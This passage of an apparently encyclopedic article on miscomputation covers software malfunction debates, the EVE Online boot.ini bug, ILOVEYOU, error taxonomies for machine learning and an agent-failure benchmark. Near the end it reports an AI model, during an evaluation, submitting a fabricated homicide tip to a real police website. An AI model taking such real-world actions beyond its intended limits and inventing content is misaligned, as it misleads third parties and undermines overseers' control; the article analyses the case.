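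Types can misfunction in a limited sense. Floridi and colleagues suppose that Microsoft Word restarts whenever a user types in a left-to-right language, switches to a right-to-left one and indents the text to the right. If OpenOffice Writer does not restart when a user does the same, Word misfunctions by comparison. The two programs are comparable because both are instances of a more general specification, or supertype. A referee asked what would happen if Word were the only word processor in the world. Floridi and colleagues answer that one could still compare it with a possible program that meets the general specification without restarting. But they doubt that a type's misfunction is a genuine malfunction, since one can always trace it to an error in the design or specification.

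Later summaries leave out this part of the claim. Buda and colleagues, for example, report only that tokens can neither dysfunction nor misfunction.

If Floridi and colleagues are right that copies of software cannot be defective, Millikan was wrong that members of a functional category can always be defective, because software has functions. But their argument depends on how strictly one defines a copy. Suppose a failing disk alters one instruction in a copy of a program, and the program still goes wrong after the owner moves the file to a sound computer. If the altered file is still a copy of the program, it is less reliable than the other copies and so dysfunctions. If it is no longer a copy, then copies cannot dysfunction, but only because the definition excludes defective ones. A screwdriver with a worn tip is still a screwdriver, so the contrast between software and tools would come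 from applying a stricter rule to software.

The claim about types has a similar weakness. Floridi and colleagues say that Word can misfunction because they treat it as a token of the supertype "word processor". By the same reasoning, a word processor that often failed to save documents should count as dysfunctional, since it would be less reliable than one can justifiably expect of word processors. They allow that one could describe a camera model that never took pictures as dysfunctional compared with cameras in general. It is hard to see why the same comparison should not apply to programs.

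### Complete control, self-containedness and EVE Online

de Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, attack the argument at a different place. They reconstruct it as resting on two assumptions. One is complete control: through the software, an engineer fully determines what the machine does. The other is self-containedness: the software is a single unit that doesn't depend on anything outside it. If both were true, any failure on sound hardware would have to be the engineer's error.

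De Haas and Houkes reject complete control because software is now too complex for any technique to reliably find every fault. They reject self-containedness because creating and running a piece of software involves many people and programs. They conclude that a digital artefact can perform badly without any hardware failure or design error, so the argument that software cannot malfunction fails.

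A fault that nobody could have found may still be a fault in the design, so the lack of complete control excuses the engineers more than it changes the classification of the error. The lack of self-containedness is the more serious objection. Floridi and colleagues' argument requires two identical copies of a program to behave alike on sound machines, but they can behave differently if the program depends on other people's software.

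The *EVE Online* update did behave differently on different machines. The game's developer, CCP, released it on 5 December 2007, though Floridi and colleagues date the bug to 2008. Thorsteinsson (2007), who directed the game's software group at CCP, explained what had happened in *About the boot.ini issue*. The game had a small file called `boot.ini`, which the update's installer was supposed to delete and replace with a new version. Windows has a startup file of the same name in the top folder of the drive. The installer script set the game's folder as the working folder and then gave the command `Delete "boot.ini"`. The engineers assumed that the command would apply to the game's folder, but without a full path it applied to the top folder and deleted the Windows file.

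Windows could recover if it was on the first partition of the boot drive. Most of CCP's own computers seem to have been set up this way, which is one reason testing missed the bug. Thorsteinsson installed the update on the evening of the release, restarted his computer and noticed nothing wrong. As Floridi and colleagues say, every copy contained the same faulty command, but only some copies stopped a computer from starting. They write of several thousand affected computers, whereas Thorsteinsson reports that fewer than 215 affected users had contacted the company, presumably only some of those affected.

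It is not obvious whose error this was. CCP's engineers wrote the command and had used the clashing file name since 2001. According to the installer's documentation, the file "should" have a full path, but a full path was actually required. Windows let an ordinary program delete a file that Windows needed to start.

According to Buda and colleagues, de Haas and Houkes end up blaming the Windows engineers for not making Windows refuse the deletion. Buda and colleagues object that this only moves the responsibility from some software engineers to others, so giving up the two assumptions may not be enough. Thorsteinsson refused to blame Microsoft. He wrote that since Windows does not protect the file, other developers must take care not to touch it.

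The objection works against anyone who wants to blame one culprit instead of another, but shifting the blame may not be the main point of de Haas and Houkes's paper. In a short post about it, also called *Can't software malfunction?*, de Haas (2025) writes that questions about what failed, why, and who could have foreseen it generally have no single, clear answer. The *EVE Online* case fits this well, because whether the missing protection in Windows was a design error depends on what Windows was supposed to do for other companies' installers, and neither CCP nor its players wrote the specification of Windows.

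### Correctness as agreement among users

In 2024, Alessandro Buda and Primiero proposed a more radical change that revised Primiero's own theory. The specification, which had authority over every level below it in the earlier theory, now shares that authority with what they call user levels. A user level is any agent or component that uses a system and places demands on it, including end users, designers, programmers, owners, policy makers, operating systems and compilers. The specification brings these demands together, and it and the implementation influence each other equally. In the definition that Manganini quotes, an artefact is pragmatically correct if and only if all the ways users use it, or ask to use it, converge in the specification.

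Manganini applies this to her traffic lights, in which a hardware fault keeps one light red for too long. Pedestrians, whom the designer had not considered, notice that they can cross while both lights are red. Crossing then is at first what Buda and Primiero call an idiosyncratic use, and it becomes an innovative use when the habit spreads. Eventually the designer may write a pause for pedestrians into the specification instead of repairing the fault, which is expert redesign. On the older theory, the delay is an error for as long as it departs from the designer's intention, however many people rely on it.

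In *A Sceptical Paradox for Computational Artefacts*, Manganini gives a further reason for not relying on the designer. A specification consists of symbols such as "Red", whose meaning has to come from what the designer intends by them. But according to the philosopher Saul Kripke's rule-following paradox, no fact settles what a person means by a sign. If we accept this premise, which Manganini does not defend, a designer's intention cannot fix what a program computes. She proposes relying on agreement among users instead, much as Kripke relied on agreement among speakers.

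### Excel art, ILOVEYOU and pragmatic miscomputation

Buda and colleagues use two cases from 2000 to show why unforeseen uses need a different treatment. Tatsuo Horiuchi, a retired man in Japan who wanted to paint without paying for materials or graphics software, began making pictures in the spreadsheet program Excel, drawing shapes with its line tool and filling them with its colour tool. In Manila, Onel de Guzman, who was 23 and could not afford an Internet connection, wrote a virus to steal passwords. The virus looked like a text file attached to an email with the subject "ILOVEYOU". It replaced files on the computer and sent itself to everyone in the user's address book, affecting about 10% of Internet-connected computers.

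The 2014 taxonomy classifies both cases as conceptual failures. The virus is a choice of bad rules, and the spreadsheet art is a misformulation of good ones. Buda and colleagues think this misses an obvious difference. Excel's developers promoted Horiuchi's technique and improved the drawing tools, while prosecutors in the Philippines charged de Guzman. Both uses began outside the specification, and both spread as other artists took up spreadsheet art and other programmers wrote more than 25 variants of the virus. The two uses began to differ only when the developers released new versions, which supported the art but by default blocked macros (small programs inside documents) from the Internet.

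Dewhurst would not call either case a miscomputation. In his view, a computer with a virus either keeps computing perfectly well or stops computing, and judged by what the virus is meant to do, everything is working. Buda and colleagues want to say that something went wrong in only one of the cases. They define a pragmatic miscomputation as occurring when an idiosyncratic use results in a function that the specification explicitly forbids, and the artefact allows that function to run. They don't count a use as an error if the specification just doesn't mention it.

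The definition separates the two cases, but not at the time the virus struck. Buda and colleagues say that the specification at first neither included nor explicitly excluded what the virus did, so by their definition the original outbreak was not a pragmatic miscomputation. Once the new versions blocked such programs, the use was forbidden, but the software no longer allowed it. The definition therefore covers only cases in which a ban exists and fails, as when a virus gets past the block. One could repair it by dropping the word "explicitly" and counting demands that nobody has written down, since computer owners surely did not want to lose their passwords in 2000 either.

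The definition also cannot replace the older classification. A stuck relay and a program that adds instead of multiplying both go wrong in ordinary use, so neither is a pragmatic miscomputation. Buda and colleagues present the theory of user levels as a complement to the levels of abstraction, which are still needed to account for such errors.

The specification is harder to determine when users disagree. Manganini describes it as a maximally consistent set of uses, meaning a set to which no further use can be added without a contradiction. There can be more than one such set. Suppose the designer demands that at least one traffic light always be red, pedestrians demand a regular pause with both lights red, and drivers demand that there never be such a pause. The designer's demand is compatible with either of the others, but those two contradict each other, so the designer's and pedestrians'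 demands form one maximally consistent set and the designer's and drivers' demands form another. Consistency alone doesn't determine which set is the specification. In Buda and Primiero's theory, the original designer decides by releasing the next version of the product, and so keeps more authority than the definition of pragmatic correctness suggests.

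## Applying the classification to learned systems

In the older classifications, the standard of correctness comes from a specification that people wrote. A program that learns from data has no such document to define its function. To build a program that tells wolves from dogs, engineers collect labelled pictures, and a learning procedure adjusts a large set of numbers until the outputs mostly match the labels. If the program later labels a dog "wolf", it is not obvious what specification it has violated.

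In *Miscomputation in software*, Petricek (2017) raised this problem through an imaginary classroom debate about an incident from January 2016. Google Translate had begun translating "Russia" from Ukrainian into Russian as "Mordor", and the name of the foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, as "sad little horse". It had picked up language that some Ukrainians used after Moscow annexed Crimea. One pupil denies that this was an error, since the system followed the specification of its learning algorithm. Another replies that the real specification must have been to translate accurately, which the first pupil dismisses as a marketing slogan.

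The teacher suggests looking at how Google repaired the error, and a third pupil applies the 2013 terms to the possible repairs. If bad training data caused the error, and the data are just an input, the program contained neither a mistake nor a failure. If Google had to change the algorithm, the program contained a mistake. A classmate finds it strange that a later repair should decide what the error was. This objection seems right, because engineers can often repair the same fault in several places. The third pupil then suggests that training data need their own specification.

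Angius and Plebe's *From Coding to Curing* (2023) describes a related change, from writing a program's rules by hand to "curing", their word for the increasingly sophisticated ways engineers prepare data before training. Buda and colleagues take this to suggest that a learned model has no functional specification, the top level of the 2013 scheme, because its function is the output of another program. Developers usually do write down some requirements, such as the task and a minimum accuracy, but a minimum accuracy only sets what share of pictures the model should label correctly, not which label each picture should get.

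### Errors of design

Buda and colleagues therefore classify errors in the whole machine-learning system, which consists of the training sample (the data), the training engine (the program that learns from the data) and the learned model (the result). The training engine is an ordinary program with its own specification. They count any error in the sample or the engine as a design error of the system, and they keep the 2013 distinction between mistakes (inconsistent designs) and failures (incomplete designs).

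Their example of a mistake in the engine is a mismatched loss function, the formula that measures how wrong an output is. Binary cross-entropy takes a probability *p* and gives a loss of −log *p* if the true label is 1 and −log(1 − *p*) if it is 0. A designer might pair it with an output layer that uses ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. The output can then be 3, which is not a probability. If the true label is 0, the loss is computed from the logarithm of a negative number and has no real value. If the true label is 1, the loss is about −1.1, lower than the loss of 0 for a perfect answer, so training would push the output even higher.

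Their example of a failure is not setting the batch size, the number of examples the engine processes between adjustments to the model. The software may then use an unsuitable default, which can cause a crash or poor training.

These two headings, inconsistency and incompleteness, leave out a common type of error. A learning rate set a thousand times too high may be consistent with every other setting, and nothing has been omitted, but it will still ruin the training. Similarly, a data sample in which every husky is labelled "wolf" is consistent and complete, but its labels are wrong.

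One error can also belong to two categories. Language systems often use a separate model to turn words into lists of numbers, so that similar words get similar lists. If that model gives a word an unsuitable list, it makes a prediction error, and the system that trains on its output has a design error.

### Are prediction errors inevitable?

A prediction error is a mismatch between a model's predicted label and the true one. Buda and colleagues call such errors inevitable in machine learning, partly because of the No Free Lunch theorem. According to this theorem, all classification algorithms perform equally well on new inputs when averaged over all possible datasets.

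To see why, suppose a learner has seen the labels, 0 or 1, of every item except one. Two possible problems match everything it has seen, one in which the missing label is 0 and one in which it is 1. Whatever the learner guesses, it is right in exactly one of the two. But a real learner faces only one problem, and may get it right. For example, a model that learns to recognise even numbers by their last digit will never make an error, although the same rule would do badly in many other possible problems. The theorem shows that no method is best for every problem, but a method can still be perfect for a particular one.

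Buda and colleagues point out that a model learns only an approximation of the target function F(X). This doesn't make errors inevitable. A model that answers "even" whenever its score is above 0.5 gives the same answer whether the score is 0.7 or 0.9.

Their argument from noise is better. They write Y = F(X) + ε, where X is the data available to the model, Y is the true outcome, and ε represents all the unobserved influences on Y. Suppose that of every 100 patients with the same recorded symptoms, 90 have flu and 10 have something else. A classifier given only these symptoms does best by answering "flu" every time, which is wrong for 10 patients. This minimum error rate is known as the Bayes error, though Buda and colleagues use that name for ε itself. Knowing all the probabilities would not reduce it. If there is no noise, as with even numbers, the minimum is zero.

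The wrong answer about one of those 10 patients is a miscomputation if the standard is the true label. But no system could meet a specification that required the true label every time, so by the 2013 scheme the mistake would be in the specification. A more reasonable specification would require the most probable diagnosis, and "flu" satisfies it. Similarly, a common randomised test for prime numbers occasionally passes a number that isn't prime. Programmers can bound the probability of this in advance, and one such answer doesn't mean that the program is broken. It seems best to say that the diagnosis is false but that the system has not miscomputed. A system miscomputes if it makes more errors than the noise requires, which usually becomes clear only over many cases.

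In a well-known adversarial example, researchers changed a picture of a panda so slightly that people could not see the difference, but an otherwise accurate classifier labelled it a gibbon with high confidence. People still see a panda, so the picture contains enough information for the right answer, and the error cannot be excused as a result of noise.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A justification error occurs when a model gives the right answer for the wrong reason. Buda and colleagues take their main example from a 2016 paper by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who trained a classifier on pictures of wolves and dogs in which the wolves often stood in snow. Ribeiro and his co-authors used LIME, a technique that estimates which parts of an input most affect the output, and found that the classifier was relying on the background.

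A classifier that identifies wolves by the snow in the background may give only correct answers, so the standard it breaks must concern its method. Primiero's 2014 taxonomy includes a similar error, the inappropriate procedure, such as trying to show that 97 is prime by checking that it is odd. But people who train a classifier rarely specify a method. Snow seems to be a bad reason because it will stop working when the classifier sees a wolf without snow or a husky in snow. Engineers can test for this by pasting images of wolves onto grass. The training sample probably lacked dogs in snow, so the case can be described as a chain in which incomplete data lead to a justification error and later to prediction errors.

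Buda and colleagues are especially concerned about justification errors in science. They accept that a model can propose good catalysts when plenty of data on earlier reactions support its proposals, but they argue that the more randomness a system uses to reach new ideas, the harder its results are to justify. Here they confuse finding a hypothesis with testing it. A catalyst that speeds up the reaction in the laboratory works even if a program picked it at random.

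### Implementation and instruction miscomputation

Buda and colleagues use the theory of user levels to add two kinds of miscomputation that depend on what the system's designers and users want.

- An implementation miscomputation occurs when the training sample, training engine, learned model or output badly implements the designer's intentions. The standard is the facts about the real world when one is judging accuracy, and an ideal unbiased distribution when one is judging fairness.
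- An instruction miscomputation occurs when the output conflicts with the end user's instructions or "informational states", which roughly means what the user knows.

They illustrate both with Microsoft's Bing Image Creator, which used versions of OpenAI's DALL-E 3. They published a selection of the 64 tests they ran between August 2024 and May 2025, and say the tests always gave comparable results.

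| Prompt | Images | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "A person holding a spoon" and "A person holding a fork" | Photorealistic, with a fair balance of genders and races | Correct |
| "A person holding a knife" | Male cartoon characters holding wooden spoons, one of them a tomato | Implementation miscomputation (unfair and inaccurate) and instruction miscomputation |
| "A person holding a knife in the kitchen" | Photorealistic, with unequal numbers of men and women | Implementation miscomputation (unfair) |

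Buda and colleagues attribute the cartoons to automatic measures against violent or racially biased images, and suggest that mentioning a kitchen made these measures unnecessary. This is plausible, though the images alone can't confirm it. If so, the designers wanted the generator to avoid threatening pictures, and replacing the knives with spoons achieved that. The images would still violate the user's instruction, but it is less clear that the generator implemented the designers' intentions badly. The cartoon style may not be an inaccuracy either, since the prompt did not ask for a photograph.

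Buda and colleagues first say that the four kitchen images have an acceptable amount of gender fairness, and later call them a miscomputation because the genders are uneven. But even a perfectly fair generator would give an uneven set five times out of eight. If it shows a man or a woman with equal odds each time, there are 16 equally likely sequences of four images, and only 6 of them contain two men and two women. A set of four men would come up once in 16 times.

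A convincing test would need many more images. In 256 images (64 sets of four), a fair generator would show between 44% and 56% men about 19 times out of 20, so 75% men would be strong evidence of bias.

### Distance from a reference

Buda and colleagues describe a better method in the same paper. It measures the distance between the distribution of a system's outputs and a reference distribution, and counts a miscomputation only if the distance exceeds a threshold. BRIO, a bias-detection tool that Primiero developed with several colleagues, uses this approach. Researchers have applied BRIO to credit scoring.

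For the kitchen images, one could use the difference between the share of men and one half. This distance is 0.25 for a set of three men and one woman. If the test flags only distances above 0.25, it passes this set and flags only single-gender sets of four, which a fair generator produces one time in eight. With 256 images, a threshold of 0.06 would flag a fair generator about one time in 20. The right threshold thus depends on the number of images and the acceptable rate of false alarms.

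Choosing the reference is harder. For people holding knives in kitchens, it could be an even split, the actual proportions among people who cook, or the proportions in the training sample. Buda and colleagues give an example in which the choice of reference determines which answer counts as a miscomputation. A system learns to classify faces by gender from pictures of men with masculine features and women with feminine ones, and then sees a man with feminine features. If it labels him female, it miscomputes because its training sample does not match the real world. If it labels him male, they say this can also count as a miscomputation, because the answer departs from the training sample.

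Buda and colleagues hope to avoid a conflict between accuracy and fairness by measuring both against an ideal, unbiased distribution. They cite a result that there is always an ideal distribution for which the two do not trade off. But a lender wants to know who will actually repay a loan, and accuracy relative to an ideal distribution does not provide that.

Manganini and Primiero take a more formal approach to correctness in *Defining Formal Validity Criteria for Machine Learning Models* (2026), which treats a learned model as a computer simulation of a target system. As Manganini summarises it, they start from three traditional definitions of a simulation relation, which states how closely one system matches another in structure. They loosen these into probabilistic and weak versions because learned models are opaque and can give different outputs for the same input. This gives three criteria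 of validity for different degrees of match. The problem of the reference remains, because someone still has to choose the target system.

### A false tip to the police

Buda and colleagues leave AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, to future work. An incident from July 2026 can serve as a test of their scheme, although the classification here is this reference's own.

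Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists several kinds of unintended behaviour by its Claude models, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes one such case. Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a false tip. The tip was marked as spam and not forwarded to the police, who later found it in the site's records. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions barred Claude from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms.

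| Classification | Why it might fit | Evidence that would support it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failure in the 2013 sense (an incomplete design) | The instructions did not mention forms | Claude stops submitting such forms when the instructions forbid it |
| Design error in the training sample or engine | Training may have rewarded finishing a task even with invented details | Training records that show such rewards |
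| Implementation miscomputation | Anthropic presumably did not intend Claude to send false reports | Claude often sends false reports under many different instructions |
| Instruction miscomputation | A false tip is arguably "destructive", and it conflicts with what the testers knew | Records of what the testers meant by "destructive" |

Other categories fit the tip less well. It is not a prediction error in the usual sense, because the task had no true label to predict. Pragmatic miscomputation requires an explicit ban, so the tip qualifies only if the word "destructive" covers it.

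More than one row of the table probably applies. The gap in the instructions helps explain why Claude submitted a form, but not why it invented the contents. One run is little evidence of how often either happens, so to separate the two, engineers could run the model many times on an offline copy of the page, with and without a ban on submitting forms, and count both submissions and invented statements.

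Anthropic's response also suggests more than one cause. According to PyTorchKR's Korean summary of its report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), the company thinks clearer task descriptions might have prevented some of the failures, but notes that ambiguous tasks also arise every day in ordinary use. Fortune reports that Anthropic is also changing its training. As Petricek's pupil objected, though, choosing a repair does not establish what the error was.

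The case also shows a gap in the 2025 scheme. An omission in the instructions for a run is not a design error as Buda and colleagues define it, because those instructions belong to neither the training sample nor the training engine. The 2013 classification handles this part of the case better.

### An engineering taxonomy of agent failures

Engineers classify agents' errors in their own ways. For *Fine-MFA*, Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected 270 failed runs in which agents operated a computer or acted in a simulated physical environment. For each run, two annotators identified the earliest error that contributed to the failure and labelled the stage at which it arose and the mechanism that describes how it arose. The stages are observation, representation, internal state, reasoning, action and verification. The nine mechanisms include misinterpreting a fact, using outdated information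 and choosing an unsuitable action for the right goal.

In one run, an agent filling in a reimbursement claim read a grade of B as an A at step 26. It therefore applied the full allowance instead of 80% at step 75 and entered too large an amount at step 83. The annotators classified the source of the failure as a misinterpretation at the representation stage.

This taxonomy has no stated connection with Primiero's work. It labels where an error arose separately from how it arose, which avoids some of the trouble with "mistake" and "failure", terms that some writers define by the cause of an error and others by the condition it breaks. However, it covers only what happens during a run. It would probably label the false police tip as a poor choice of action at the reasoning stage, and it has no label for an omission in the instructions or a fault in the training. Primiero's levels can include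 these because they extend to the people who design the system.

The labels have proved hard for AI models to apply. Zhao and colleagues tested five models, each with and without tools for inspecting the records. The best combination, GPT-5.6 Sol with one of the tool sets, chose the same stage as the annotators in 53% of runs, the same mechanism in 33% and both in 23%. The annotators had settled their labels by discussion, so the low scores may reflect unclear boundaries between categories as well as the limits of the models.

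Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a detailed diagnosis helps an agent recover. Five models restarted each failed task from just before the original error. They succeeded in 30.9% of attempts when given the error's location and its two labels, and in 31.9% when also given the evidence for the diagnosis and an account of how the error had spread. Because the models had the labels in both conditions, the experiment does not show whether classifying an error helps correct it. That question is closer to what Fresco and Primiero wanted to test with their software class.
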